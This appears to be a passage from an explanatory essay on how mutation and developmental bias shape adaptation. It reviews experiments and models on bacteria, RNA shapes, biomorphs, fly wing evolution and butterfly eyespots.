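Haemoglobin in high-altitude birds provides a smaller, independent piece of evidence. In birds and mammals, DNA mutates unusually often where a C is followed by a G. Cano and colleagues describe a comparison of 35 pairs of high- and low-altitude bird populations, in which researchers linked ten different protein changes to plausibly adaptive differences in how tightly haemoglobin binds oxygen. Six of the ten involved mutations at C–G sites, when about one would be expected by chance. The sample is small, but it comes from wild, sexually reproducing vertebrates, and the changes affected a trait that matters to the whole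 animal.

### How closely adaptation follows mutation rates

An excess of transitions shows that mutation bias has some influence on adaptation. To measure how much, Cano and colleagues estimated β for three species in 2022. The value of β is 1 when mutation rates have a proportional influence and 0 when they have none.

| Species | Adaptive changes | β (95% interval) | Correlation between predicted and observed changes |
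|---|---|---|---|
| Baker's yeast | 713 | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.21) | 0.68 |
| *E. coli* | 602 | 0.98 (0.71 to 1.25) | 0.41 |
| Tuberculosis bacterium | 4,413 | 0.85 (0.31 to 1.37) | 0.16 |

All three estimates are compatible with a fully proportional influence, although the interval for tuberculosis also allows a much weaker one. Some of the yeast and *E. coli* changes were probably passengers, harmless mutations that spread because they were in the same genome as a helpful one. Cano and colleagues estimate that passengers made up about 24% of the changes in yeast and 13% in *E. coli*. They calculate that the effect would remain statistically significant until those shares reached about 65% and 44%.

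Even with β near 1, the model behind these estimates leaves most of the pattern unexplained. It explains about 46% of the variation in yeast, 17% in *E. coli* and less than 3% in tuberculosis (the squared correlations). The *katG* mutation alone makes up 445 of the 4,413 tuberculosis changes. As in the simulations, selection explains more of the pattern when few different changes are helpful.

Selection may not explain everything the model misses, because the model uses only six mutation rates, one for each kind of swap. Actual rates also depend on the surrounding DNA, as the swimming experiment showed. The efficiency of one repair system in *E. coli* varies about 43-fold with the letters on either side of an error, according to *Mutation bias and adaptation in bacteria*.

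Comparing species helps to separate the effects of mutation and selection, because if transitions were more useful everywhere, they would be common among adaptive changes whatever a species' mutation bias. Gitschlag, Stoltzfus and McCandlish (2025), in *Molecular adaptation reflects taxon-specific mutational biases*, gathered 5,488 adaptive changes from 14 species, along with separate measurements of each species' mutation rates. The ratio of transitions to transversions among new mutations varied about tenfold across the species. In species where transitions arose more often, they also made up more of the adaptive changes (β = 0.82).

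A further analysis covered all six kinds of swap and allowed some kinds to be more useful than others in every species. The remaining differences between species still gave a β of 0.71 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.91). At that value, a tenfold difference in the odds of a mutation goes with about a fivefold difference in its odds among adaptive changes. The influence is strong but less than proportional, though errors in measuring the mutation rates would also lower the estimate. Half the species contributed 37 adaptive changes or fewer. The study shows a correlation across species, so the evidence of cause has to come from the manipulation experiments.

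### Single letters, large effects and microbes

Most of this evidence comes from single-letter DNA changes with large effects in microbes. A critic could accept all of it and still doubt that mutation bias matters for traits such as wing shape or body size.

The restriction to single-letter changes is the easiest part of that objection to answer. Schenk, Zwart and colleagues evolved *E. coli* in the antibiotic cefotaxime for about 500 generations (*Population size mediates the contribution of high-rate and large-benefit mutations*, 2021). They kept 72 populations at an effective size of about 2 million and 24 at about 200 million. The small populations relied more on large deletions and duplications of DNA, and the large ones more on single-letter changes.

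Schenk and colleagues estimated that helpful deletions and duplications arose about 300 times as often as helpful single-letter changes, but gave an average advantage of 14%, compared with 41% for the single-letter changes. At those rates, a helpful single-letter change would appear about once in 23 generations in a small population and about four times per generation in a large one. The large populations therefore usually had the better mutations available, and competition between variants removed much of the bias toward the more frequent ones. These estimates are indirect, because they came from fitting a simulation to the observed mutations.

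Here the bias also seems to have affected the trait. The small populations lost the TEM-1 gene by deletion about twice as often as the large ones. The deletion gave almost no advantage and apparently spread because it happened so often, but it removed the enzyme that further mutations could have adapted to break down cefotaxime. One such mutation adapted the enzyme in 54% of the large populations and in none of the small ones.

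The large populations ended up about 50 times as resistant as the small ones. Losing the enzyme can't explain the whole difference, because large populations have more helpful mutations of every kind to draw on. The researchers also raised the dose as each population adapted, so the large populations faced more of the drug. But populations that adapted the enzyme became more resistant than those that deleted it, whereas in the mutator experiment different mutations led to similar resistance.

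All 14 species in the 2025 comparison are microbes, but the birds and most of Stoltzfus and McCandlish's natural cases are multicellular. Cano and colleagues also describe a similar pattern in human blood. As people age, some blood-forming cells acquire mutations that make them multiply faster than their neighbours. The most common of these in the gene *DNMT3A* occurs at a C–G hotspot, although a rarer mutation at the same position in the protein gives cells a larger growth advantage. But blood cells don't exchange genes as they divide, so in this respect they evolve more like bacteria than like a population of animals.

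Large effects are a bigger obstacle to generalising from antibiotic experiments, which probably overstate how much of adaptation mutation rates explain. With advantages as large as those of the rifampicin mutations, the chance of fixation can't vary much. Among mutations with advantages of 0.1% to 1%, a tenfold difference in advantage gives nearly a tenfold difference in the chance of fixation. Mutation rates would still matter there, but they would explain less of the difference between outcomes.

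The evidence is also selective, which is hard to correct. Cano and colleagues note that most studies of adaptation include no genetic analysis, and that studies of traits affected by many genes usually identify regions of DNA rather than the mutations themselves. Biologists can test for mutation bias only where they know the mutations, and the easiest mutations to find are those that have a large effect on their own.

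Mutation bias doesn't always determine the outcome over long periods either. *Mutation bias and adaptation in bacteria* points out that mutation may push all bacterial genomes toward A and T, yet some remain rich in G and C. This example concerns the composition of whole genomes rather than a response to a single new challenge.

These datasets don't settle the question for traits that depend on many genes. Gitschlag and colleagues write that their results have "no direct relevance" to such traits, because the data come mainly from short experiments with microbes. To test the idea for these traits, biologists would need to know which forms of a wing or limb, for example, arise most often before selection acts, then compare them with the forms that evolved.

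## Does a lasting bias change where adaptation ends or only the route?

Most of the experiments so far recorded only the first few steps of adaptation, and some stopped at the first. They can't show whether a population that starts with a frequent mutation later picks up a rarer, better one.

### One peak or several

In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright pictured adaptation as a climb across a landscape. Each point is a genotype, meaning a complete DNA sequence or the part a biologist is studying. Its neighbours are the genotypes one mutation away, and its height is its fitness. A peak is a genotype fitter than all its neighbours. When mutations are rare and selection is strong, a population makes an adaptive walk, moving from one genotype to a fitter neighbour until it reaches a peak and stops.

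The number of peaks depends on epistasis. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) defines epistasis as the dependence of a mutation's effect on the genotype in which it occurs. Without epistasis, the effects of mutations add up and the landscape has one peak. A population ten helpful mutations below that peak can acquire them in any of 3,628,800 orders, with fitness rising at each step. A mutation bias makes some orders far more likely, but they all end at the same peak.

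In the earlier population of 1,000, variant A gives a 1% advantage and variant B gives 2% but arises a tenth as often, so A spreads first in about five out of six such populations. What happens next depends on epistasis, which affects how well individuals with both variants do.

| Advantage of having both | After A has spread | Where populations end |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | B adds 2% and spreads after about 25,000 generations | All have A and B |
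| 1.5% | B adds 0.5% and spreads after about 100,000 generations, and then losing A helps | All have B alone |
| −1% | B is harmful | Five in six have A alone, one in six have B alone |

If having both A and B gives 3%, there is no epistasis, and the bias affects only the order. If it gives 1.5%, the bias also lengthens the route. A population that gains B first reaches the peak in one step, while one that gains A first must then gain B and lose A. This is still the only peak, so every population reaches it as long as mutation can undo A.

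If having both A and B is worse than having neither, the landscape has two peaks, and most populations end on the lower one. To leave it, a population would have to lose A before gaining B. In a population of 1,000, a single copy without A has less than a one-in-ten-billion chance of taking over by luck.

This mutual conflict is the reciprocal sign epistasis that came up in the dispute with Svensson. Srivastava and colleagues cite proofs that, if every mutation changes fitness, a landscape with several peaks must contain it. But with enough genes, a landscape can have a single peak even though almost every pair of mutations conflicts in this way, because other mutations provide a path around the conflict. So a conflict between two changes doesn't prove that a population that took the worse one is stuck.

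### What bias does on measured landscapes

Cano and Payne (2020), in *Mutation bias interacts with composition bias to influence adaptive evolution*, tested this on 746 landscapes built from laboratory measurements. Each landscape describes binding by a transcription factor, a protein that switches genes on or off by binding to a short stretch of DNA. The genotypes are eight-letter DNA sequences, and a genotype's height is how strongly the protein binds to it. Cano and Payne simulated populations evolving toward stronger binding, with mutation biases ranging from almost all transversions to almost all transitions.

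When mutations were rare, the bias changed the chance of reaching the highest peak. On landscapes where the uphill routes consisted mostly of transversions, that chance was 0.12 with a strong bias toward transitions and 0.31 with a strong bias toward transversions. A bias can therefore help or hinder, depending on whether it favors the mutations that lead uphill. Even with the better bias, more than two-thirds of the walks failed to reach the highest peak, so the bias wasn't the main obstacle.

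When mutations were plentiful, the bias did not change that chance, but it still affected which sequences were present once the population had settled.

The heights in this study are real, but the evolution is simulated, and the most extreme biases go beyond what biologists have measured in the relevant species. The measured biases range from roughly none in the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* to nearly five times the expected ratio of transitions to transversions in the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana*.

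### The arrival of the frequent

Even if every mutation were equally common, some forms would arise more often than others because more genotypes produce them. The standard example is RNA, a chain of four kinds of chemical unit that folds back on itself. Many RNA sequences can fold into the same shape, and random mutation is much more likely to produce a shape that a billion sequences fold into than one that only ten do.

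Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The Arrival of the Frequent*, worked out how long a population takes to find a given form. Suppose it produces M mutants per generation, and a fraction φ of them have the new form. The probability that the form hasn't appeared after t generations is about e^(−Mφt). This falls to one half when

t = ln 2 / (Mφ)

so the typical discovery time is inversely proportional to φ. With ten mutants per generation, a form that makes up one mutant in a thousand takes about 69 generations to find. A form that makes up one in a billion takes about 69 million.

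The fraction φ depends on where the population is, but it is roughly proportional to the share of all genotypes that produce the form. In simulations of short RNA molecules, forms with a similar φ still differed about tenfold in discovery time, because neighbouring sequences tend to have similar neighbours. That difference is small compared with the overall range, since Schaper and Louis estimated that the slowest accessible forms would take about ten billion times as long to find as the fastest.

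A larger population shortens the search only if its members differ. Extra copies of one genotype have the same neighbours, so they don't bring the population any closer to forms beyond those neighbours.

Schaper and Louis then gave a simulated population two ways to improve. One RNA shape was common among the mutants and moderately fit, while the other was rarer and fitter, and no single mutation led from one to the other. The common shape was much more likely to take over, even when the rare one was far fitter. Schaper and Louis called this the "arrival of the frequent", a play on the botanist Hugo de Vries's 1904 remark that natural selection "cannot explain the arrival of the fittest".

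Besides arriving sooner, the common shape could soon reappear if it was lost by chance, because a population keeps producing the same neighbouring forms while it stays on one genotype. At higher mutation rates, though, the population found the rare shape fairly regularly.

Forms with many genotypes can also have an advantage after they arrive. At high mutation rates, their mutated offspring more often keep the same form, so they lose fewer offspring to harmful changes. Biologists call this the "survival of the flattest". It depends on a balance between mutation and selection among forms already present, whereas the arrival of the frequent depends on the better form being absent.

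### RNA shapes in nature

If discovery times differ this much, natural RNA should consist mostly of easily found shapes. Dingle, Ghaddar and colleagues (2021), in *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace*, checked this with a public database of RNA molecules that have a function in the cell but don't code for a protein. They used software to predict how these molecules and random sequences fold, then grouped the results into broad shapes that ignore small differences.

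About 10¹² such shapes are possible for molecules 126 letters long, but the natural molecules had 68 of them. In *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024) report that all 68 are among the 96 shapes that random sequences produce most often. Across the six lengths that Dingle and colleagues studied, between a thousand and a million random sequences were enough to produce essentially every shape in the database. A shape's frequency among random sequences also predicted its frequency in nature, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.95.

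Uneven research interest may have distorted the database. The shape that includes transfer RNA, which biologists have studied intensively, turns up more often than random sampling predicts. But the pattern held across all the lengths, and also in a second database that determines shapes by comparing related sequences instead of folding them in software. Researchers' preferences would be unlikely to match random folding so closely.

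Dingle and colleagues conclude that the ultimate cause of the pattern is bias in which variants arise, not natural selection. That seems right for the broad shapes. But selection still mattered a great deal within each shape because, as Martin and colleagues point out, a random sequence with the right shape would be unlikely to do a given molecule's job.

The comparison can't show whether evolution missed anything better, because nobody knows how fit the unused shapes would be. If some common shape can do almost any job well enough, the bias determined which shapes life uses with little loss of function. This resembles Svensson's point about interchangeable genes, except that here the bias has affected physical form as well as DNA.

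### Dawkins's biomorphs

Martin and colleagues studied a similar bias in biomorphs, which are easier to picture. Biomorphs are branching stick figures, some of which look like trees or insects, drawn by a program that the biologist Richard Dawkins described in *The Blind Watchmaker*. Each has nine whole-number genes. Eight set the directions and lengths of the lines, and the ninth sets how many times the figure branches. Dawkins picked the figures he liked and had the program mutate them, showing how selection can build complicated forms in small steps.

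Martin and colleagues drew all 46,118,408 biomorphs within a limited range of gene values and found about 9.8 million distinct shapes. Around 9 million of these come from only two genotypes each, while some of the simplest come from about 100,000 or more. This is largely because a figure with few branchings doesn't use all its genes. An unused gene can take any of its seven values without changing the drawing, so each one multiplies the number of genotypes that produce it by seven. Some simple shapes are rare, but Martin and colleagues found no complex shape that was common.

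They then repeated the two-peak test with a population of 500. About 1% of mutations to the starting figure produced one improved shape, and about 0.02% produced an even fitter one. At the mutation rate they used, the common shape would appear about once every 230 generations and the rare one about once every 12,000. The rare shape seldom took over first at any of the fitness advantages they tested.

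Martin and colleagues built the two peaks into this test. They made every shape other than those three fatal, and no single mutation turned the common improvement into the rare one. The simulation therefore shows that an arrival bias can determine which of two peaks adaptation reaches, but it gives no reason to think that biomorphs would have two such peaks under other rules.

Another of Dawkins's examples shows how selection can reach a rare form. He once lost the genes of an insect-like biomorph and took a long time to breed it again. Martin and colleagues chose a similar beetle, which only 4 of the 46 million genotypes produce, and found a 13-mutation route to it from a single dot. A population changing at random would have about a 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ chance of following that exact route, because it would have to make the right one of 18 possible mutations 13 times in a row.

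But if each figure on the route were fitter than the one before, selection would keep every correct step, and the population would only have to wait for one mutation in 18 each time. A form can be extremely rare among all genotypes and still be easy to reach if each step towards it increases fitness. Mutations that leave the figure unchanged also help, because they let a population drift to genotypes one mutation away from the next improvement.

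### How a bias uses up its own mutations

On a landscape with one peak, the bias also weakens as adaptation proceeds, because the population uses up the helpful mutations that arise most often. Tuffaha, Varakunan and colleagues (2023), in *Shifts in Mutation Bias Promote Mutators*, show this with some simple algebra. Suppose M mutations are possible, and a fraction f of them are helpful. The favoured class makes up a fraction a of the possible mutations but a fraction b of those that arise. After n helpful mutations have become fixed, the helpful fractions left in the favoured and neglected classes are

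f₁ = f − (b/a)(n/M)

f₂ = f − ((1 − b)/(1 − a))(n/M)

Since b is larger than a, the favoured class runs down faster.

In a hypothetical population, 1,000 possible mutations are transitions and 2,000 are transversions, and 10% of each type are helpful. If 70% of the mutations that arise are transitions, the first 50 helpful mutations to become fixed will be about 35 transitions and 15 transversions. That leaves 6.5% of transitions and 9.25% of transversions still helpful. From then on, 7.3% of new mutations will be helpful if the population keeps its bias, compared with 9.0% if the bias switches so that only 10% of new mutations are transitions.

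The algebra assumes that there is no epistasis and that mutations spread one at a time. Tuffaha and colleagues dropped both assumptions in simulations and got the same pattern. With a 70% bias toward transitions, the mutations that spread reflected the bias closely at first and less closely later. After 100,000 generations, a transversion was about twice as likely as a transition to be helpful.

The β values close to 1 come mainly from short experiments, where this depletion has probably barely begun, so they may overstate how strongly a bias affects a long adaptive walk.

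*Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations* (Sane, Parveen and Agashe, 2025) looked for signs of depletion in living bacteria. About 54% of single-letter mutations in ordinary *E. coli* are transitions, compared with 33% if every change were equally likely. The researchers made six other strains by deleting DNA-repair genes. Four had a stronger bias toward transitions, with up to 97%, and two had the opposite bias, with up to 98% transversions.

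Sane and colleagues started each new generation of colonies from a single arbitrarily chosen colony, to collect mutations before selection could favor some over others. They sequenced the resulting bacteria, kept about 100 lines per strain, each with exactly one new mutation, and measured how fast each line grew in a rich broth and in a simple glucose medium.

As Sane and colleagues had predicted, the strains with a reversed bias had the largest share of helpful mutations, about 2.5 to 12 times the share in the strains with a strengthened bias, and a smaller share of harmful ones. The team infers that *E. coli* has a finite stock of helpful mutations and that its long-standing bias has used up many of the helpful transitions.

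That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Transversions might help *E. coli* more often regardless of its history, although the laboratory measurements that Stoltzfus and McCandlish cite show little overall difference between transversions and transitions. A direct test would be to let bacteria adapt for a long time with a bias toward transversions, then check whether transitions had become the better source of improvements.

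Two other results don't fit well. Earlier simulations predicted that reversing any long-standing bias would help, but reversing the bias between mutations toward A or T and mutations toward G or C made no difference. Sane and colleagues suggest that this bias has flipped more often in the past, so the beneficial mutations in neither class have been used up. In glucose, three strains with almost the same share of transitions differed in how many of their mutations were beneficial, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

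If depletion is common, it supports the view that a bias only delays adaptation, since a population that has used up the frequent improvements depends increasingly on the rare ones. But depletion doesn't change which peak the population is already climbing. Tuffaha and colleagues saw the same depletion on landscapes with epistasis, where running out of helpful transitions may just mean that the population is near the top of a low peak.

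### A fast but inferior solution

The soil bacteria that regained the ability to swim show both outcomes. In the earlier experiment, six silent DNA letters created a hotspot that made one mutation in *ntrB* arise far more often than any other. *Mutational hotspots lead to robust but suboptimal adaptive outcomes in certain environments* (Flanagan, Horton and Taylor, 2023) compares strains with and without those letters in a rich medium and in a minimal medium with ammonium as the only source of nitrogen.

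The hotspot strain began swimming within 2 to 6 days in both the rich and the minimal medium. The other strain took 3 to 9 days in the rich medium and 3 to 13 in the minimal one, but its mutations were much more varied. In the minimal medium, 13 of the 16 mutants that Flanagan and colleagues tested swam faster than the hotspot mutant. This is probably because the hotspot mutation alters *ntrB*, which helps control how the cell uses nitrogen, and so does more harm when ammonium is the only nitrogen source.

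When the researchers put equal numbers of both non-swimming strains on the same plate, the hotspot strain was alone at the leading edge in 11 of 12 trials. In the other trial, both strains started to swim at about the same time. The slower strain had access to better mutations, but they were of little use once the hotspot strain had spread.

A different test had the opposite result. Flanagan and colleagues started the hotspot mutant in equal numbers with the fastest swimmer from the minimal medium, a strain with a different *ntrB* mutation. That strain won in both media, so the hotspot mutant's success in the races had depended on appearing first.

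These experiments lasted days or weeks, and the races stopped at the first mutation that restored swimming, so they don't show whether hotspot populations in the minimal medium would stay behind permanently.

In *Transient mutation bias increases the predictability of evolution*, Horton, Ali and Taylor (2023) followed a second step of adaptation in the rich medium. They let eight mutants that had regained swimming in different ways evolve for another week. Many gained a second mutation, in the gene *ntrC*, that made them swim better still and probably wouldn't have helped without the first. Bacteria that had started with a mutation in the gene *glnA* gained this second mutation less readily. The hotspot acts on only one step, but that step affected which improvements were available next.

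In the rich medium, the hotspot led to the strongest swimming that the researchers observed, but in the minimal medium the same bias was a poor guide, at least at first. How often a mutation occurs doesn't guarantee that it leads to a high peak or to a low one.

### Conditions for a new destination

A bias changes where adaptation ends only if the frequent change blocks the uphill route to the better change and spreads before the better change is established. Whether this happens depends on population size as well as the shape of the landscape. In the two-peak example, most populations of 1,000 end with A, but the earlier population of a million would usually end with B on the same landscape.

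If a population can still take a fitter step toward the highest peak from wherever the bias has led it, it will eventually do so, and the bias will only have caused a delay. This holds only while the landscape stays the same. Schaper and Louis note that if the environment changes faster than a population can discover a rare form, that form may never spread, however fit it would have been. Such delays can be long. In one laboratory experiment, *E. coli* was still improving after 50,000 generations.

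The argument that bias only delays adaptation also requires that the disfavored mutations can still occur. A population that could produce only transitions would stop adapting wherever no transition increased fitness, even with unlimited time and a single-peaked landscape.

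## Do species diverge in the directions that development favours?

Almost any population can produce both transitions and transversions, so a mutation bias rarely puts a DNA change out of reach. But a mutation can change a wing or a limb only by changing how it develops, and many mutations may disturb development in much the same way. Some wing shapes may therefore arise often and others hardly ever, as with the RNA shapes in the "arrival of the frequent".

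### Measuring developmental bias

To measure developmental bias, biologists look for variation that selection has barely affected, because selection has already removed some of the variation in wild populations. One way is to let mutations build up in small inbred lines for many generations and then measure how much the lines differ.

Another way is to compare the left and right sides of the same animal. A fly's two wings have the same genes and grew in the same conditions, so irregular differences between them come from small accidents of development. If the position of one vein junction often differs between the wings and that of another hardly ever does, development controls the first less tightly. Left–right differences also isolate the effect of development better than differences among mutants, which depend partly on how often each gene mutates.

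Either method shows how much wing shape varies in each direction. A direction here is a particular combination of movements, such as two cross-veins shifting toward the wing tip while the other veins stay put. If M is the table of variances and covariances among mutants and v is a direction of length 1, the variance in that direction is vᵀMv. Biologists calculate a similar table, R, for how fast species have diverged, using a family tree so that close relatives don't count as independent cases. They then compare the two across many directions by fitting a line:

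log(variance in R) = log k + b × log(variance in M)

The slope b has much the same meaning as β did for single mutations, with 1 for a proportional match and 0 for none.

### Fly wings over 185 million years

*Mutation predicts 40 million years of fly wing evolution* (Houle, Bolstad and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to more than 50,000 wings, recording the positions of 12 vein junctions on each. About 12,000 wings came from lines of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* that had accumulated mutations, and about 21,000 came from 117 kinds of fly, nearly all in the fruit-fly family. The rest came from a single Florida population and showed how much inherited variation a species carries at one time. Mutation predicted divergence among species well, with a slope of 1.02.

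That slope is probably too high. Jiang and Zhang (2020), in *Fly wing evolution explained by a neutral model with mutational pleiotropy*, point out that Houle's team chose its directions from the average of M and R, which favours directions that the two tables share. In simulations, this method gave a slope near 1 whatever the true slope was. When Jiang and Zhang chose the directions from M alone, the slope for the real wings fell to 0.54. Houle, Bolstad and Hansen still argued in a later preprint that the relationship is close to proportional.

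Two studies of other flies avoided the problem by taking the directions from a separate set of measurements. In *Developmental bias predicts 60 million years of wing shape evolution*, Rohner and Berger (2023) estimated the bias from left–right wing differences in 87 males of the black scavenger fly *Sepsis punctum*, measuring every wing twice to separate real differences from measurement error. The bias matched divergence among 36 kinds of scavenger fly. It also matched the effects of mutations in *D. melanogaster*, although that fly's lineage separated from that of *S. punctum* about 64 million years ago.

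*Macroevolution along developmental lines of least resistance in fly wings* (Rohner and Berger, 2025) then extended the comparison to 43 fly families whose common ancestor lived about 185 million years ago. The wing shapes came from published drawings and photographs of 933 species. For the 19 species that had both, the two sources gave closely matching measurements.

| Where the bias was measured | Divergence it was compared with | Slope b | Share of variation explained |
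|---|---|---|---|
| Mutations in *D. melanogaster* | Fruit-fly family | 1.02 (0.54 on reanalysis) | 92% in the original analysis |
| Left–right differences in *S. punctum* | Scavenger flies | 1.27 | 77% |
| Left–right differences in *S. punctum* | Fruit-fly family | 0.60 | 38% |
| Mutations in *D. melanogaster* | 43 fly families | 0.66 | 79% |
| Left–right differences in *S. punctum* | 43 fly families | 0.61 | 76% |

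Species do seem to diverge more in the directions that the bias favours, though over the longest period the relationship is less than proportional. At the slope of 0.66 found there, a direction with 100 times the mutational variance diverges about 20 times as fast. But these comparisons aren't independent, because they rely on the same two species for the bias and the 2025 study reuses wings from the earlier ones.

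*Variation in mutational (co)variances* cites a match like the one in fly wings for the size of nematode embryos over 100 million years. It also explains that such long-lasting matches are surprising because mutations are rare and populations are finite, so the variation that mutation supplies should fluctuate over tens to hundreds of generations.

### Much less change than mutation allows

Wings diverged most in the directions where mutation supplied the most variation, but the pace of divergence rules out the simple version of the idea that scarce variation limited divergence in other directions. Even without selection, separate lineages gradually drift apart, and in theory the variance between them grows each generation by twice the variance that mutation adds.

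Houle and colleagues assumed ten generations a year and found that wings had diverged at less than a ten-thousandth of the rate at which mutation supplies variation. About 19 years of mutation (187 generations) would supply as much variation as the species accumulated in a million years. The average change per million years was only 0.7 standard deviations of the inherited variation within one population, while breeders can change wing shape by several standard deviations in tens of generations.

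The 2025 study found a similar gap. Across the 43 families, divergence was about 10,000 times smaller than drift would produce, even assuming only one generation a year. Most flies have more than one, so the real gap is larger.

A shortage of new wing shapes therefore can't explain why wings changed so little. Something must have removed nearly all the variation that mutation supplied, and any explanation of the match must also account for that removal.

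### Why bias and divergence might match

Development may constrain evolution, so that species diverge mainly in the directions where it supplies usable variation. Alternatively, past selection may have shaped development, so that flies now vary most in ways that used to be helpful or at least harmless. Or the same functional demands, such as those of flight, may have shaped both development and the divergence between species, in which case species would have diverged in these directions even if development had favoured others.

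The constraint explanation is compatible with the slow pace only if most of the variation is unusable. Many mutations affect more than one trait (pleiotropy). If nearly every mutation that alters the wing also harms something else, selection will remove it even when the new wing works well. Houle and colleagues considered this implausible, because a proportional match would require about the same share of mutations to be harmful in every direction.

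A slope nearer 0.5 removes that requirement. Jiang and Zhang simulated wings whose shape had no effect on fitness. Each mutation to the wing could also disturb other traits, typically 15 or so, that did affect fitness. Directions with more mutations involved more of these other traits, so selection removed a larger share of their mutations. The simulated wings diverged slowly, with a slope below 1, as in real flies.

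Two groups have looked for these side effects in living flies, with different results. Rohner and Berger raised 71 genetic lines of *S. punctum* and compared wing shape with lifespan, growth, survival and reproduction. They found no connection, but acknowledge that the experiment could have missed a subtle one.

In *Apparent stabilizing selection explains micro- and macroevolution of Drosophila wings*, Brändén and De Lisle (2026) found that among 1,806 flies, those with wings further from the average shape had less reproductive success. They kept each fly in a vial with a brown-eyed rival and a brown-eyed mate for two days, then identified its offspring by their eye colour. The effect was about ten times stronger in males, which may be why the *S. punctum* experiment, which measured only female reproduction, found none.

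Brändén and De Lisle think the mutations behind unusual wings probably also did harm elsewhere in the body, and that this was the problem rather than the wings themselves. Flies hardly need to fly in a small vial, and this population had lived in the laboratory for more than 500 generations. Also, 29 flies with missing cross-veins reproduced about as well as normal flies, though 29 is too few to rule out a moderate effect.

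It is less clear that this selection was strong enough to keep wing shape stable for millions of years. Brändén and De Lisle put their estimate into a model of drift around a single best wing shape. The model reproduced the observed divergence with an effective population of about 140, with an upper limit near 5,000, whereas some estimates for *D. melanogaster* exceed a million. In the model, lineages also lose their differences within thousands of generations, but closely related flies still have similar wings after millions of years.

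Selection on wing size alone could have a similar effect. *Persistent selection on size explains micro- and macroevolutionary alignments in fly wings* (Cai, 2026) reports simulations in which every mutation affected both size and shape, but only size affected fitness. Shape still diverged in the directions that mutation favoured, but about 100 times more slowly than without selection. That leaves another factor of 100 to explain. Cai notes that stronger selection would slow shape further, but nobody knows whether selection on size is that strong in nature.

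In all these models, developmental bias influences the direction in which wings diverge, while selection on something other than wing shape keeps divergence slow. Jiang and Zhang's simulation and Cai's also show that wings can diverge in the directions development favours even when no wing shape is better than another. This gives some support to constraint, but such a constraint needn't have kept flies from evolving better wings.

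The other two explanations give selection on the wing a larger role. Suppose large flies do best with one wing shape and small flies with another. Over a long time, selection might favour genes that make wing shape change with size in that way, and so make other changes in shape rarer. Selection reshapes the effects of mutations fairly quickly in some models, but only under restrictive conditions in others. Houle and colleagues note that interactions between genes can even shift these effects away from what selection favours.

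The same demand could also guide divergence directly, as lineages evolve larger or smaller bodies with wings to match. Among 127 fly species with known wing sizes, the shape change that accompanies a change in size lay along directions in which both development and species varied more than expected by chance. But when Rohner and Berger removed this common size effect from the data, the match hardly weakened. The slope went from 0.66 to 0.71 for mutations and from 0.61 to 0.55 for left–right differences. Demands related to size may contribute to the match but can't account for most of it. Other demands might, though nobody has identified them.

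### Telling the explanations apart

If bias limits the pace of evolution, wings should evolve fastest when they change in the directions that development favours. Rohner and Berger tested this on the branches of the fly family tree and found a slightly negative correlation between how fast wings evolved and how closely the change followed the bias. It was −0.23 when they measured bias from left–right differences and −0.15 when they measured it from mutations. This is evidence against a simple constraint, though the correlation might also be lower if harmful side effects are more common in the favoured directions.

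A constraint should also affect recent adaptation, perhaps more than ancient divergence, because populations have had less time to overcome it. In *S. punctum*, wing shape differs between northern and southern populations, apparently as an adaptation to climate. Rohner and Berger found that 14% of the developmental variation lay in the direction of this difference, compared with 5% in a random direction. The bias might have helped a little, but most of the change was in the relative width of the wing, which the bias doesn't particularly favour.

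Brändén and De Lisle found that selection was strongest in the directions where wings now vary most. If selection had shaped development, it should have been weakest in those directions. They conclude that development itself probably maintains the pattern of variation. This result counts against the idea that past selection produced the bias, but it comes from one laboratory population, where selection may have little in common with selection on ancestral flies.

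A better test would measure the effects of new mutations in lineages that have used their wings differently for a long time. If the bias changed along with the demands on the wing, selection probably shaped it. If the bias stayed the same and the lineages still diverged along it, constraint would be more likely. The similarity between fruit flies and scavenger flies doesn't help much to distinguish these explanations, because their wings may have faced similar demands throughout.

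The ideal test of whether a bias has its own effect would be to change the bias while keeping selection the same, as researchers did with swimming bacteria. They can't do that for 185 million years of wing evolution, but they can select against a bias and see whether it persists.

### Selecting against the bias in butterfly eyespots

The African butterfly *Bicyclus anynana* has a row of eyespots on each wing, each with a white centre, a black ring and a gold ring. Eyespots on the same butterfly tend to be similar in size and in how much gold they have. In *Differences in the selection response of serially repeated color pattern characters*, Allen, Beldade and colleagues (2008) compared the results of selecting with this tendency and against it.

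For size, they bred some lines for two large eyespots or two small ones, and others for one large and one small. For colour, they bred some lines for two black or two gold eyespots, and others for one of each. They bred two separate lines for each type of selection, and each line lasted ten generations. In each generation, roughly the 40 most extreme of about 200 females became the mothers of the next.

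Before the experiment, the two chosen eyespots looked about as hard to separate in size as in colour. The genetic correlation between them, which measures how far the same genes affect both, was 0.58 for size and 0.68 for colour, with overlapping margins of error. Both traits also changed quickly when selection pushed the two eyespots in the same direction, size by 4 to 6 standard deviations and colour by 2 to 3.

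Selection made the eyespots differ in size much more readily than in colour. Lines selected for one large and one small eyespot changed about as fast as those selected for a matching pair, and soon produced size combinations that the original population had lacked. Lines selected for different colours changed about a sixth as fast as those selected for matching colours, and some didn't change measurably. After ten generations, none had produced a new combination of a black eyespot and a gold one.

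The way eyespots develop suggests a reason. Cells at the centre of each eyespot release a chemical signal, and a stronger signal makes a larger eyespot. Mutations can alter one centre without altering its neighbours. Colour depends on how much signal the surrounding cells need before they turn black or gold, and this threshold seems to be the same across much of the wing.

The researchers checked this by pricking young wings where no eyespot normally forms, which makes an extra one grow. The extra eyespots were more golden in the lines bred for gold than in those bred for black. Selection had evidently changed how a wider area of the wing responded, including parts the researchers hadn't selected.

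This is good evidence that the usual measure of bias can mislead. Two traits with similar correlations responded very differently, and the correlations didn't show whether any inherited variation could separate the eyespots. In AI proposer terms, unequal eyespot sizes were unlikely but within the support. Unequal colours may have been outside it, although ten generations in populations of this size can't show that the necessary mutations never occur. Allen and colleagues also accept that the size lines may have started with useful rare variants that the colour lines happened to lack.

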